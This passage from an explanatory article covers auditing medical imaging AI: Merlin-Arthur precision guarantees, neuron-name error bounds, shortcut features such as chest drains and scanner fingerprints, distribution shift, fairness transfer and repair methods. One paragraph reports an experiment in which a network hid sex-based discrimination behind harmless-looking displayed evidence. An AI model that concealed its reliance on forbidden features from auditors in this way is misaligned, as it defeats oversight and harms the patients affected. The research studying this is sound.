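| *k* | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 0.44 |

A fragment unrelated to the class would have a precision of 0.5, so the guarantee in the last row is useless. The error rates are estimates, so the auditor should use their upper bounds. If Morgana succeeds on 10 of 500 images, the estimate of ε<sub>s</sub> is 2%, but its upper bound at 95% confidence is 3.4%. Using the upper bound reduces the guarantee for a *k* of 5 from 0.85 to 0.80.

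### Fish, fruit and feature correlation

Wäldchen and colleagues explain κ with an invented set of 14 pictures in two classes. In the first class, six pictures each show a different fish, and a seventh shows six pieces of fruit. In the second class, six pictures each show a single piece of fruit, and a seventh shows all six fish.

Merlin can select a fish for the first class and a piece of fruit for the second, and Arthur can learn to accept this. This strategy works for six of the seven pictures in each class. Morgana can exploit it only in the two crowded pictures, so both error rates are 1/7. But every fish and every piece of fruit appears exactly once in each class, so a fish gives no information about the class. The true precision is therefore 0.5, even though the error rates make the classifier look fairly trustworthy.

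The error rates don't reflect this because the fish are spread over six pictures in one class and concentrated in a single picture in the other, where they give Morgana only one chance to succeed. The number κ measures this imbalance and is 6 here. With α = 1, the formula guarantees a precision of at least 0.36, which is correct because the true value is higher. An auditor who ignored the imbalance and set κ to 1 would calculate 0.71 and issue a false certificate.

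Nobody knows how to calculate κ for a real collection of images. It is at most the number of different fragments an image contains, which for rectangular cut-outs of a fixed size is roughly the number of pixels. This bound is far too large to give a useful guarantee. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that κ and 1/α are small. They suggest that Merlin would have difficulty finding a troublesome set of features even if the dataset contained one. Any certificate of this kind has to list this conjecture among its assumptions.

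Small-scale tests so far support the assumption. The team trained classifiers to distinguish two handwritten digits, such as 2 and 4. These images are simple enough for the same fragment to recur (one fragment of a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s), so the team could estimate the precision directly. The guaranteed value was always below the estimate, but it was close for large fragments and much too low for very small ones.

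The other experiment is more relevant to an audit because it imitates a dishonest developer. Using census records, the team trained a classifier to accept only men and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without a soundness requirement, Merlin selected "education" for men and "working hours" for women, so Arthur could discriminate while the displayed evidence looked harmless. When training required at least 90% soundness, Merlin went back to revealing sex. A heavier penalty stopped this, but accuracy then fell to 45%, close to chance, and the discrimination ended. The team had already removed marital status and relationship from the records, which Merlin could otherwise have used as substitutes for sex.

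A regulator could therefore require developers to build such classifiers, and an auditor could check their soundness with a separately trained Morgana. This Morgana would have to be at least as powerful as the developer's Merlin, or α would be small. The method cannot certify a device already on the market, because an ordinary network uses the whole image rather than only a displayed fragment.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to larger images. A pretrained network first turns each image into a list of concept scores, and Merlin and Morgana select a few concepts instead of pixels. Arthur classifies the image from these concepts alone. This version is easier to train and to read, and in the paper's experiments it also reduced the use of shortcuts.

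The guarantee now applies to each class separately, but it is no easier to verify. Turan and colleagues state that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data. Checking the precision directly requires the same concept values to recur in many images, which rarely happens when the scores are continuous. The team therefore uses the theorem to motivate measuring completeness and soundness, and does not calculate the guaranteed precision in its experiments. An auditor also has to trust the network that supplies the concepts. If its score for "collapsed lung" actually responds to drains, the displayed evidence will look medically sound when it is not.

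### Guarantees for the names of neurons

That risk also applies to the neurons and autoencoder units described earlier. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that supposedly detects lung opacity but responds to one hospital's markings on the film. The paper provides an error bound for the names given to neurons, which also applies to probes and sparse autoencoder units.

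Most naming methods compare the neuron's activity with each concept on a list, using a set of test images, and choose the concept that matches best. The match on the test images may differ from the true match over all images of that kind. If the measure is accuracy (how often the neuron and the concept are both present or both absent), then with confidence 1 − δ the two differ, for every concept on the list, by at most

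*r* = √[ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*)]

where *M* is the number of concepts on the list and *n* is the number of test images. The chosen concept is therefore at most 2*r* worse than the best one on the list. For 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and 95% confidence, 2*r* is 0.046.

Accuracy is a poor measure for rare features, though. If 1% of the images show a drain, a neuron that never activates matches the concept "drain" 99% of the time. AUROC avoids this problem but needs many more images. Its bound has an extra factor of ρ(1 − ρ) in the denominator under the square root, where ρ is the share of images that show the concept. For the drain in 1% of images, 2*r* grows from 0.046 to 0.46, which is nearly the whole distance between chance and perfect. Reducing 2*r* to 0.05 would take about 860,000 images. Collecting a test set in which the suspect features are common is more practical. Yan and colleagues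 found that precision (the share of images activating the neuron that show the concept) converged much faster than AUROC in simulations with a concept present in one image in a thousand.

A neuron might get a different name if the test images were different. To measure this, the team draws a new set of images at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and names the neuron again. After 100 rounds, it lists the names, starting with the most frequent, until they account for at least 95 of the rounds. A neuron's name is more trustworthy if the list contains only that name than if it contains ten. When the team applied this to a network trained on everyday photographs, one naming method gave fairly stable and concrete names, while another gave more varied and abstract ones, such as "bibliographic".

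Yan and colleagues also calculate a minimum probability that the list contains the right name. The calculation assumes that the right name was among the candidates and that it matches the neuron better than every other candidate by a fixed margin. In their X-ray example, the minimum would not hold if the auditor had not thought to include "hospital marking" as a candidate. The calculation also treats the 100 rounds as independent, although they reuse the same images. If those images are unrepresentative, the same error can occur in every round, so an auditor should not rely on the stated probability alone.

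To certify how much the model relies on a neuron whose name is already certified, the auditor still has to switch the neuron off for a random sample of patients and count how often the model's decision changes.

### Unlisted features and medical judgement

Twenty certificates, each for one feature, can all be true and the model can still be unsafe if it relies on a feature they don't cover, such as the ECG electrodes that affected one of Sybil's predictions. Testing more patients does not solve this, because it only tightens the bounds for the features the certificates already cover.

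An auditor can cover some unlisted features by testing a whole region. Suppose the auditor replaces everything outside the chest cavity with the same area from other patients' images, and the model's decision does not reverse for any of 300 patients. The 1% bound then applies to the combined effect of replacing text markers, electrodes, gown snaps and anything else in that area, including things nobody noticed. It does not apply to a drain inside the chest or a scanner's noise pattern, which remain in the part of the image the auditor kept.

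A certificate cannot establish that a feature is medically valid. If 95% of the X-rays that show a drain also show pneumothorax, a fragment with a drain has a precision of 0.95, and a Merlin-Arthur classifier that selected drains could obtain an excellent guarantee. Wäldchen and colleagues acknowledge that features with high precision can still be spurious. The drain is a shortcut because doctors insert it after the diagnosis, which the calculation does not take into account.

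Doctors also have to judge whether the certified rate is acceptable. If a hospital X-rays 20,000 patients with drains over several years, a bound of 1% allows for up to 200 reversed decisions. Most of these would do little harm to patients already being treated for a collapsed lung, but 200 missed cancers would be a disaster.

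## How changes in clinical data void a certificate

A certificate about a population can fail in a new hospital, even though a model with fixed weights gives the same image the same score everywhere. The certificate describes an average over the images that the auditor sampled, and the new hospital's images are different. It can also fail in the original hospital if that hospital buys another scanner or changes how it treats patients.

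Certificates for a single image remain valid when clinical data change. If a verifier has proved that no allowed change to certain pixels reverses the decision on one X-ray, the proof holds for that X-ray at any hospital, as long as the model's weights stay the same. The same is true of a stability certificate obtained by revealing random patches of one image. The result of a randomisation test is more limited. The test compares a region's real content with random content typical of one collection, and another hospital's images would supply different random content.

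Changes in clinical data can void only the certificates that cover future patients. A bound on reversed decisions depends on which patients have drains and what their X-rays look like. The completeness and soundness of a Merlin-Arthur classifier are error rates on one test set. Even the certified name of a neuron depends on how well its activity matched a concept in one set of images.

### How far the bound can rise

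Suppose an auditor has certified that erasing the drain reverses the model's decision for at most 1% of the patients who have one. Let *R* be the set of all images on which erasing the drain would reverse the decision. *R* depends only on the model and the editing tool, so it is the same at every hospital, but hospitals differ in how often images from *R* arrive. Let *P*(*R*) be the probability that a patient's image belongs to *R* at the audited hospital, and *Q*(*R*) the same probability at the new one.

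The total variation distance between the two populations is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of images *S*:

*d* = max |*P*(*S*) − *Q*(*S*)|

It is 0 if the populations are identical and 1 if they have no images in common. Since *R* is one of the possible sets, its probability cannot differ between the hospitals by more than *d*, so

*Q*(*R*) ≤ *P*(*R*) + *d*

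At a distance of 0.10, a 1% bound becomes an 11% bound, and the actual rate can rise nearly that far. Suppose the new hospital resembles the old one except that a tenth of its patients have a new type of drain, and erasing this type always reverses the decision. If the rate among the other patients is 1%, the overall rate is 0.9 × 1% + 10%, or 10.9%. The formula also assumes that the editing tool works equally well on the new images, which the auditor has to check separately.

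Measuring *d* is difficult. Two X-rays are almost never identical pixel for pixel, so directly comparing two samples would give a distance of 1 even if both came from the same hospital. An auditor can instead train a classifier to predict which hospital an image came from. If it labels 70% of the new hospital's images and 40% of the old hospital's images as "new hospital", *d* is at least 0.30. But a better classifier might find a larger difference, so this method gives only a minimum for *d*, not the maximum that the bound requires.

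The minimum distance is often enough to show that the bound is useless. At a distance of *d*, no classifier can tell the hospitals apart with an AUROC above ½ + *d* − *d*²/2, which is 0.595 when *d* is 0.10. If any network exceeds 0.595, the distance is more than 0.10 and the 1% bound has risen above 11%.

Most of the differences that identify a hospital probably don't affect whether erasing a drain from an image reverses the model's decision, so the true rate of reversals may hardly change. To find out whether it has, the auditor has to know what kind of change occurred in the data.

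### When the disease becomes rarer

A change in prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease, can change how strongly a feature indicates disease, even if the feature itself stays the same. Suppose a drain appears in 60% of X-rays with pneumothorax and 5% of those without. If 10% of patients have pneumothorax, 6% of all X-rays show both pneumothorax and a drain, and 4.5% show a drain alone, so the drain's precision as a sign of pneumothorax is 57%. If only 1% of patients have pneumothorax, the shares are 0.6% and 4.95%, and the precision is 11%.

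Real collections differ by more than this. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists pneumothorax rates for six public collections of chest X-rays, and the table applies the same invented drain frequencies to those rates.

| Collection | Images with pneumothorax | Precision of a drain |
|---|---|---|
| SIIM (US) | 28.4% | 83% |
| CheXpert (US) | 8.7% | 53% |
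| NIH-CXR14 (US) | 4.7% | 37% |
| MIMIC-CXR (US) | 3.4% | 30% |
| VinDr (Vietnam) | 0.7% | 8% |
| PadChest (Spain) | 0.3% | 3% |

SIIM and NIH-CXR14 both come from Bethesda, Maryland, so how researchers select images can matter as much as where the images come from. A precision guarantee, such as the Merlin-Arthur theorem's, holds only at the class balance used to calculate it.

A bound on reversed decisions can fail too. Suppose erasing the drain reverses the decision for 0.1% of patients who have both a drain and pneumothorax, and for 2% of those with a drain but no pneumothorax, where the model has no collapsed lung to support a positive answer. If the prevalence of pneumothorax is 10%, the reversal rate among all patients with drains is 0.9%. If the prevalence is 1%, most patients with drains don't have pneumothorax, and the rate is 1.8%. The total variation bound would have allowed 47%.

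A change in disease prevalence does not show up in the AUROC, because the diseased patients and the healthy ones each look the same as before.

Many methods for handling distribution shift assume that the mix of images changes but the probability of disease for any given image stays the same. This standard assumption, called covariate shift, fails when prevalence changes. In the drain example, the probability of disease given a drain falls from 57% to 11%. *Navigating Distribution Shifts in Medical Image Analysis* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024) attributes shifts to imaging modality, scanning protocol, patient demographics and time, and adopts the covariate shift assumption. An auditor should therefore check which assumption a method makes before using it to transfer a certificate.

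### New hospitals and new scanners

In 2020, many research groups published networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way for *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. All the negative X-rays in their first dataset came from NIH-CXR14, and all 408 positive ones came from an online repository of figures from scientific papers and websites. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly. The networks did well on new images from these sources, but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals, in the Valencia region of Spain.

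The team then swapped the letters that mark the patient's left or right side between a positive and a negative X-ray. This multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 for the negative image by about a million and divided those for the positive image by about 280. When the team instead swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, at most four had a larger effect. An auditor could have run this test before anyone used the networks outside their first hospital.

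Labelling does not seem to explain the drop either. The Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some infected patients have normal X-rays, but the drop persisted when the team counted only X-rays on which a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. Simpler networks did no better.

Other shortcuts kept working in the new hospitals. Networks could still detect the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, and in both datasets the positive and negative images differed in how patients were positioned. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from the disease. A drop in AUROC at a new hospital is therefore good evidence of a shortcut, but a stable AUROC doesn't rule one out, because the shortcut may work there too.

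People cannot always see the feature that changes. In *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025), researchers built a breast MRI training set in which every slice with a tumour came from a scanner with a 1.5-tesla magnet and every slice without one came from a 3-tesla scanner. They report that the two kinds of image look the same to the eye. Networks trained on this set scored 99% on validation images with the same link between magnet and tumour, but 52–55% on test images without it, compared with 77–82% for networks trained on randomly chosen patients. They had learned to recognise the magnet's strength, so at a hospital with only 3-tesla scanners they would have classified nearly every slice as tumour-free. When the team linked tumours to the patients' ethnicity, menopausal status or type of surgery instead, test accuracy was 69–77%.

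A perfect link between scanner and disease is rare in practice, but a much weaker one can do harm. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) studied photoacoustic imaging, which sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue emits as it absorbs the light. It found that four devices of the same model each left their own signature, through broken sensors, noise patterns or differences in laser energy.

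Two of the devices had produced images of 295 people, about half with narrowed leg arteries. The team corrected the known faults in these images, but a network could still identify the device with an AUROC of 1.0. From a patch three millimetres square at a single wavelength, the AUROC was 0.74. By the formula above, an AUROC of 0.74 implies a total variation distance of at least 0.28, and an AUROC of 1.0 implies a distance of 1. The total variation bound would therefore give no guarantee for a model moved from one of these machines to the other.

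The researchers measured the link between device and disease with the phi coefficient, which is 0 when there is no link and 1 or −1 when the link is perfect. If a study has equal numbers of patients and healthy people and uses two devices equally, a phi of 0.5 means that one device scanned 75% of the patients and 25% of the healthy people. A classifier trained on data with this phi did well only on test sets where the link was at least as strong and ran in the same direction. Bias was already visible at a phi of 0.25, which corresponds to 62.5% and 37.5%. A classifier trained on data with no link performed consistently across all the test sets.

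A network was likely to learn the shortcut partly because the device was much easier to recognise than the disease, for which the AUROC was about 0.77. The two devices were also different versions of the same device model, and identical versions might differ less. But images from a single device can also change as its sensors wear out or the maker updates its software. If a study scans its patients first and its healthy volunteers a year later, a network can learn to tell the groups apart by the age of the sensors.

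### A different mix of patients

Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection from Boston, to study how fairness changes when a model is used on data from elsewhere. For a disease, they defined the fairness gap as the difference between two groups in the share of ill patients that the model misses. For the label "no finding", they compared how often the model wrongly called ill patients in each group healthy.

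Networks that encoded age, sex or race more strongly tended to have larger gaps between patient groups. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" and age, and 0.59 for pneumothorax and sex. Training methods that discourage networks from using these attributes as shortcuts worked well on images from the same hospital as the training data. For enlarged hearts, ordinary training produced a gap of about 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those under 40, and the corrective methods closed it while keeping a similar AUROC.

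The team then tested the Boston networks on five other collections. Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston generally had a higher one elsewhere, but fairness did not transfer reliably. For effusion and age, the correlation between fairness in Boston and fairness elsewhere was 0.98. For pneumothorax and sex and race combined, it was −0.50, so networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. The correlation was negative for five of the 16 pairs of finding and demographic attribute, and positive but weak for another three.

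Removing a shortcut does not ensure fairness elsewhere, because the new images can be harder for one group than for another. The fairness gap at the new site is

new gap = old gap + change in group 1's error rate − change in group 2's error rate

Training can reduce the gap between groups at the first hospital, but it cannot control how much each group's error rate changes at the next. One network trained on CheXpert called ill women and ill men healthy at rates that differed by only 0.1 percentage points. On the Boston images, the rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men, which widened the gap to 3.2 points. An auditor could have truthfully certified that the gap was small at the first hospital.

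Yang and colleagues also asked which network a developer should choose when only data from the first hospital are available. Across 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute, choosing the network that encoded the attribute least led to a smaller gap at other hospitals than choosing the network with the smallest gap at the first. They report a *p*-value below 10<sup>−90</sup> for this comparison, which is impossible with 42 independent results and probably comes from treating resampled copies of the data as new evidence. The finding is still plausible, because a network that does not encode sex cannot rely on it.

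### Different labelling habits

Doctors at different hospitals also label images differently. A change in labels alone voids certified error rates and precision, because both compare the model's decisions with the labels. A bound on reversed decisions remains valid, since the images and the model's decisions stay the same.

When a model does worse at a new hospital, the cause could be the scanner or the labels. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to divide the drop in performance between the process that produces the images and the process that produces the labels. The method estimates how well the model would do if only one of these had changed, then averages the effect of each change over the two orders in which the changes could be made.

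They tried it on networks that outline brain lesions in multiple sclerosis, using scans of 53 patients from four centres, each outlined by seven annotators. They measured performance with the Dice score, which compares the overlap of two outlines with their total size. When they trained on one annotator's outlines and tested on another's, they attributed an average drop of 7.4% to annotation and 1.6% to the images. When they moved the network to a new centre, they attributed 2.6% to annotation and 6.5% to the images.

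The order is as expected, but the figures varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the average in every case. The second experiment tested only one new centre, and the researchers have not yet tried the method on artificial data with a known cause. For now, a hospital could use the method to decide whether to investigate the scanner or the labels first.

### Features that the audit set lacks

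An audit of existing images can miss a feature that none of them contains, or that all of them share. Suppose a hospital owns only scanner A and audits the invented model from earlier, in which the number *b* is 1 for images from scanner B and 0 for images from scanner A. Two training runs produce two versions of the model, the first with a weight of 0 on *b* and the second with a weight of 1.5. Since *b* is 0 for every image in the hospital, both versions give identical scores, so no test on unedited images could distinguish them. When the hospital installs scanner B, healthy patients on the new scanner score 0.12 under the first version and 0.38 under the second. If the hospital flags every score above 0.3, the second version flags all of these healthy patients.

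D'Amour and colleagues (2022), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind. These models can behave differently in use, although developers often treat them as interchangeable. The paper gives examples from several fields, including medical imaging. Google Research's *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* notes that behaviour in use can vary even between training runs. A certificate therefore does not carry over when a developer retrains the model on the same data with a different random starting point.

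Datasets differ in the shortcuts they contain. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, researchers trained networks to detect specific shortcuts and applied them to four collections of COVID-19 X-rays. In COVIDx, which computer scientists assembled, image sharpness and contrast differed between positive and negative cases. The three collections that medical professionals curated showed no such difference. Comparing positive and negative images in one of those three would therefore not reveal that a model trained on COVIDx relies on sharpness.

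An auditor can edit X-rays to add features that the audit set lacks. Any X-ray can be sharpened or blurred, and an object such as an electrode can be inserted, as Sobieski and colleagues did with nodules. This works only for features the auditor has thought of, which excludes those such as the noise pattern of a scanner that has not been built yet.

### Explanations and lists of diagnoses

The auditor's own tools can also become less reliable on new images. *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts* (Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan, 2025) tested methods that explain a decision by selecting a few regions of the image. The methods picked out the eye, beak and head pattern on familiar bird species, but often picked scattered fragments and background on related species outside the training data. Scores on the insertion and deletion tests fell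 by up to 40%.

Part of that fall may come from the classifier, which will produce a lower insertion score when it is less sure about an unfamiliar bird, even if the explanation is right. The examples are also bird photographs, not scans. But the result fits the earlier finding that Grad-CAM agreed with radiologists less often on X-rays from Vietnam, so an auditor who reuses a heat-map method at a new hospital should test it again there.

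Statistical guarantees can fail for some patients while the average still looks good. Conformal prediction is a method that returns a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, with a guarantee that the list contains the right one for, say, 95% of patients. It works as follows:

1. For each of a set of images with known diagnoses, calculate a score for how poorly the true diagnosis fits the model's output.
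2. Find the threshold that about 95% of these scores do not exceed.
3. For a new patient, list every diagnosis whose score is at or below the threshold.

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that the new patient's score is equally likely to take any rank among earlier patients' scores. This condition may not hold at a new hospital.

Akhtar and Tanveer (2026), in *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift*, set thresholds on one collection of skin images and tested them on another, ISIC 2019. With the BiomedCLIP model and one recent version of the method, the lists of possible diagnoses included the right one for 96.4% of patients, which is above the target, but for only 77.0% of those with actinic keratosis, a scaly patch that can develop into cancer. With a more basic version, the figures were 91.2% overall and 19.5% for the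 worst-covered disease.

They then developed a repair called CALCoDe, which uses held-out images from the first collection to find diseases with poor coverage, sets a more generous threshold for them, and refers unfamiliar images to a doctor. This raised coverage for actinic keratosis to 97.0%. Across four models and two new collections, coverage was at least 95% for every disease.

The improvement made the lists almost useless, because a list of every diagnosis is always right but rules nothing out. On ISIC 2019, the lists contained an average of 6.71 of the seven possible diagnoses, and the system referred 13% of patients to a doctor. On a collection of ordinary clinical photographs, they contained an average of 4.99 of five diagnoses, and the system referred 32%. Akhtar and Tanveer acknowledge that they only observed the coverage on the new collections, and that the guarantee does not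 extend to those collections.

### Reweighting the original audit

If the auditor knows how the new hospital's patients differ, it may be possible to adjust the old results instead of repeating the audit. Suppose the auditor erased the drain from 300 X-rays, 240 with a wide drain and 60 with a narrow one, and no decision reversed. For a hospital with the same mix of drains, the bound is 1%. At the new hospital, half of the drains are narrow. If the reversal rates are *r*<sub>w</sub> for wide drains and *r*<sub>n</sub> for narrow ones, the new rate is

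0.5*r*<sub>w</sub> + 0.5*r*<sub>n</sub>

In the worst case, all the reversals occur with narrow drains. The auditor saw no reversals among 60 patients with narrow drains, which limits *r*<sub>n</sub> to 4.9% at 95% confidence, so the new bound is 2.4%. Reweighting therefore makes the bound less precise whenever the new hospital has more of the patients whom the first audit rarely included. If the first audit had included no narrow drains, *r*<sub>n</sub> could be as high as 100% and the bound would be 50%.

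The calculation also assumes that each type of drain has the same reversal rate in both hospitals. A new scanner could change these rates, and reweighting by drain type would not correct for that.

To avoid choosing the groups by hand, an auditor can weight whole images. Gordaliza and colleagues train a classifier to estimate the probability *c* that an image comes from the new hospital. With equal numbers of images from both hospitals, each old image gets the weight *c*/(1 − *c*). An image with a *c* of 0.5 has a weight of 1, and one with a *c* of 0.99 has a weight of 99, so a few patients can dominate the result. If the classifier separates the hospitals perfectly, as the network did with the two photoacoustic devices, every old image has a weight near zero and reweighting cannot work. The method also needs enough images from the new hospital to train the classifier, and a correct account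 of how the images and labels arise.

### Bounds for the worst case

An auditor without any data from the new hospital can issue a certificate that holds for every shift up to a stated size. The total variation bound gives one such certificate, but even a modest distance such as 0.10 allows a 1% rate to rise to as much as 11%.

A tighter bound is possible if no set of images is more than *k* times as likely at the new hospital as at the old one. The reversal rate can then grow by at most a factor of *k*, so if *k* is 3, a 1% bound becomes 3%. But nobody can confirm from a sample of images that *k* is 3, and the assumption fails completely if the new hospital uses a type of drain that the old one never used.

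The most useful worst-case bounds allow only one thing to change. If only the prevalence of pneumothorax changes, the overall reversal rate lies between the rate for drain patients with pneumothorax and the rate for drain patients without it. An auditor who tests 300 patients from each group and sees no reversals can certify a 1% bound at any prevalence. The auditor doesn't need to correct for testing two groups, because the certificate is issued only if both pass. This method requires twice as many patients, and the certificate is still void if the new hospital also has a different scanner.

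An auditor can resample the test set to see how a model responds when the link between a feature and the disease changes. Bender and colleagues selected patients so that the link between imaging device and disease ran from one extreme to the other, and plotted the AUROC at each strength. A flat line suggests that the model does not use the device to predict disease. This method requires only the model's outputs and a record of which device took each image, but the auditor soon runs out of patients with the rarer combinations of device and disease.

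### Auditing at several hospitals

The most dependable response is to repeat the audit on the new hospital's own patients. Bounding the reversal rate at 1% again requires testing about 300 randomly chosen patients with a drain and finding no reversals. A small hospital may need years to see that many. The auditor also needs another panel of readers to check that the editing tool produces realistic results on images from the new scanner.

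Measuring accuracy at several hospitals is easier than auditing which features a model relies on, but does not replace it, since the COVID-19 networks used some shortcuts that worked at more than one hospital. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution in a study contribute both positive and negative cases. Otherwise the hospital predicts the label, and comparing diseased and healthy patients also means comparing hospitals.

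Passing at several hospitals is limited evidence that a model will pass at the next one. If an auditor picks ten hospitals at random and the model passes in all of them, the share of hospitals where it would fail could still be as high as 26%, by the same calculation that gives 1% for 300 patients. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 hospitals. Hospitals that agree to an audit are also not a random sample, because they are more likely to have research staff and modern scanners. For a hospital deciding whether to use a model, an audit of 300 of its own patients is therefore cheaper and more informative than an audit across several hospitals. That certificate also holds only until the hospital's patients, equipment or treatments change.

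## After the audit: repair, monitoring and repeat testing

A hospital that learns its model relies on a feature without justification can stop using the model, use it for fewer patients, change the images it receives, or have it retrained. The best choice depends mainly on which patients the fault affects and who has access to the model's weights.

Withdrawing a model makes sense when it fails the patients it is meant for. The hypothetical pneumothorax model, for example, detects 95% of cases already treated with a drain but only 40% of untreated cases. But withdrawing it would take away the early alert for the untreated patients it does flag. The hospital should therefore compare the model with what would happen without it, not with a perfect model.

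Restricting the model's use is quick and requires no access to the weights. It works if staff can recognise the affected images and do not need the model for them. For example, a model that scores images from scanner B too high can stay in use on scanner A. Restriction doesn't help when a model relies on chest drains, because the model would then be used only for patients already under treatment.

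Correcting the input means removing the feature before the image reaches the model, for example by cropping out text markers. A hospital can do this even if it can see only the model's outputs, but it has to audit the correction too, since covering a feature with a black rectangle can itself change the model's score. Some features also survive correction, as the signatures of the two photoacoustic devices did.

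Of these options, only retraining changes what the model itself relies on. It requires the model's weights, suitable training images and usually a record of which images show the feature, so only the maker can retrain a commercial product.

### Recalibrating for the chest drain

A fifth option is to leave both the image and the network alone and adjust the score. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, start from the observation that ordinary training matches a model's average score in each group to the share of that group who have the disease. Suppose 75% of the training X-rays with a drain show pneumothorax, and 25% of those without. The model will then give too high a score to patients with drains and too low a score to the others. To correct a score *r*, one converts it from the group's own prevalence π<sub>*g*</sub> to a prevalence π* that is the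 same for both groups:

*r*′ = *ar* / [*ar* + *b*(1 − *r*)], where *a* = π*/π<sub>*g*</sub> and *b* = (1 − π*)/(1 − π<sub>*g*</sub>)

If π* is 50%, the correction divides the odds by 3 for patients with a drain and multiplies them by 3 for the rest. The score of a healthy patient with a drain falls from 0.60 to 0.33, and the score of a patient with an undrained pneumothorax rises from 0.40 to 0.67, so the patient with the pneumothorax now correctly ranks higher.

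In their experiments, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate calibration curve for each group instead of applying the formula directly. They trained a convolutional network on CheXpert images in which drains usually accompanied pneumothorax. The network had an AUROC of 0.995 when separating pneumothorax with a drain from healthy lungs without one, but only 0.23, far worse than chance, when separating pneumothorax without a drain from healthy lungs with one. After recalibration, both figures were 0.73.

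The first AUROC fell sharply, although the paper describes both as rising. A successful repair should cause this fall, since the drain no longer helps. The result also suggests that the network had learned real signs of pneumothorax but that the drain outweighed them. Retraining only the last layer on a small balanced set did less well, giving a harmonic mean of the two AUROCs of 0.56, compared with 0.73 for recalibration.

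The test set had only 100 images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease. An AUROC of 0.73 on 25 diseased and 25 healthy images has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.59 to 0.87. The team repeated the training ten times, but this does not narrow the interval.

The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. If a drain detector misses the drain of the healthy patient above, the correction raises the score from 0.60 to 0.82 instead of lowering it to 0.33. The detector that supplied the CheXpert labels had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images, and the team kept only the X-rays on which the detector was most confident. A hospital cannot exclude patients because the detector is uncertain about them, so an auditor should test the network, the detector and the correction together.

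### Separating the disease from the shortcut

Other repairs change what the network encodes. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) compared several on chest X-rays from CheXpert, retinal scans and handwritten digits. In the X-ray test, the disease was effusion and the shortcut was the patient's sex, which matched the diagnosis in 95% of the training images. In the retinal test, the disease was drusen (deposits under the retina) and the shortcut was an artificial noise pattern.

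Their networks reduce each image to four numbers. Two predict the disease and two predict the shortcut, and training penalises any statistical dependence between the pairs. One method measures this dependence with distance correlation, which equals zero only when the pairs are independent. Another trains an extra network to estimate their mutual information. An adversarial method keeps all the numbers together and trains the network to prevent a second classifier from predicting the shortcut from them. Rebalancing, the simplest repair, shows the network the rare combinations of disease and shortcut more often.

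The table gives the AUROC on test images in which the link between shortcut and disease was reversed from training. It also shows how accurately a simple classifier could predict the patient's sex from the numbers used to predict effusion (chance is 50%).

| Training method | AUROC, effusion | AUROC, drusen | Sex read correctly | Minutes to train, effusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.74 | 85% | 6 |
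| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 0.90 | 67% | 2 |
| Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.93 | 69% | 19 |
| Distance correlation | 0.49 | 0.88 | 76% | 14 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 0.98 | 54% | 3 |
| Mutual information | 0.85 | 0.97 | 52% | 52 |

Müller and Berens recommend combining distance correlation with rebalancing, but on the X-rays rebalancing alone did about as well (0.84 against 0.85, with a spread of four or five points between training runs). The combination's clearer advantage on the X-rays is that the model encodes less about the patient's sex, but this does not by itself show that the model relies on sex less. A developer could reasonably try rebalancing first. It also raised the AUROC on CheXpert's ordinary test set from 0.79 to 0.88.

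All these methods require shortcut labels for the training images. How much they helped depended on how strong the shortcut was. On the digits, no method helped much until the shortcut matched the class label in more than 85% of the training images, whereas on the X-rays several already helped at 70–85%.

### The Reveal2Revise cycle

Labelling thousands of images for a newly discovered shortcut is expensive, and Reveal2Revise is a procedure that reduces the work. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, applied it to skin photographs, endoscopy images of the gut, chest X-rays and electrocardiograms (ECGs). It has four steps:

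1. Estimate how much each internal unit contributed to each prediction, group the images or the units by similarity, and have a specialist inspect the unusual groups.
2. Use a few images that show the suspect feature to find a direction in the network's activity that separates them from the rest. Rank the other images along this direction, check the highest by eye, correct the labels and repeat.
3. Retrain or edit the network so that it uses this direction less.
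4. Test the network again with the feature inserted into images of every class.

The first step found plasters, rulers and reflections in the skin photographs. It can miss a very common shortcut, because a group containing half the images doesn't look unusual. It missed noise that the team had planted in the ECGs, but another way of grouping the predictions revealed it. In the second step, a direction identified X-rays showing pacemakers with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.91 for the best single neuron in the same layer. It also found images with artefacts that the existing labels had missed.

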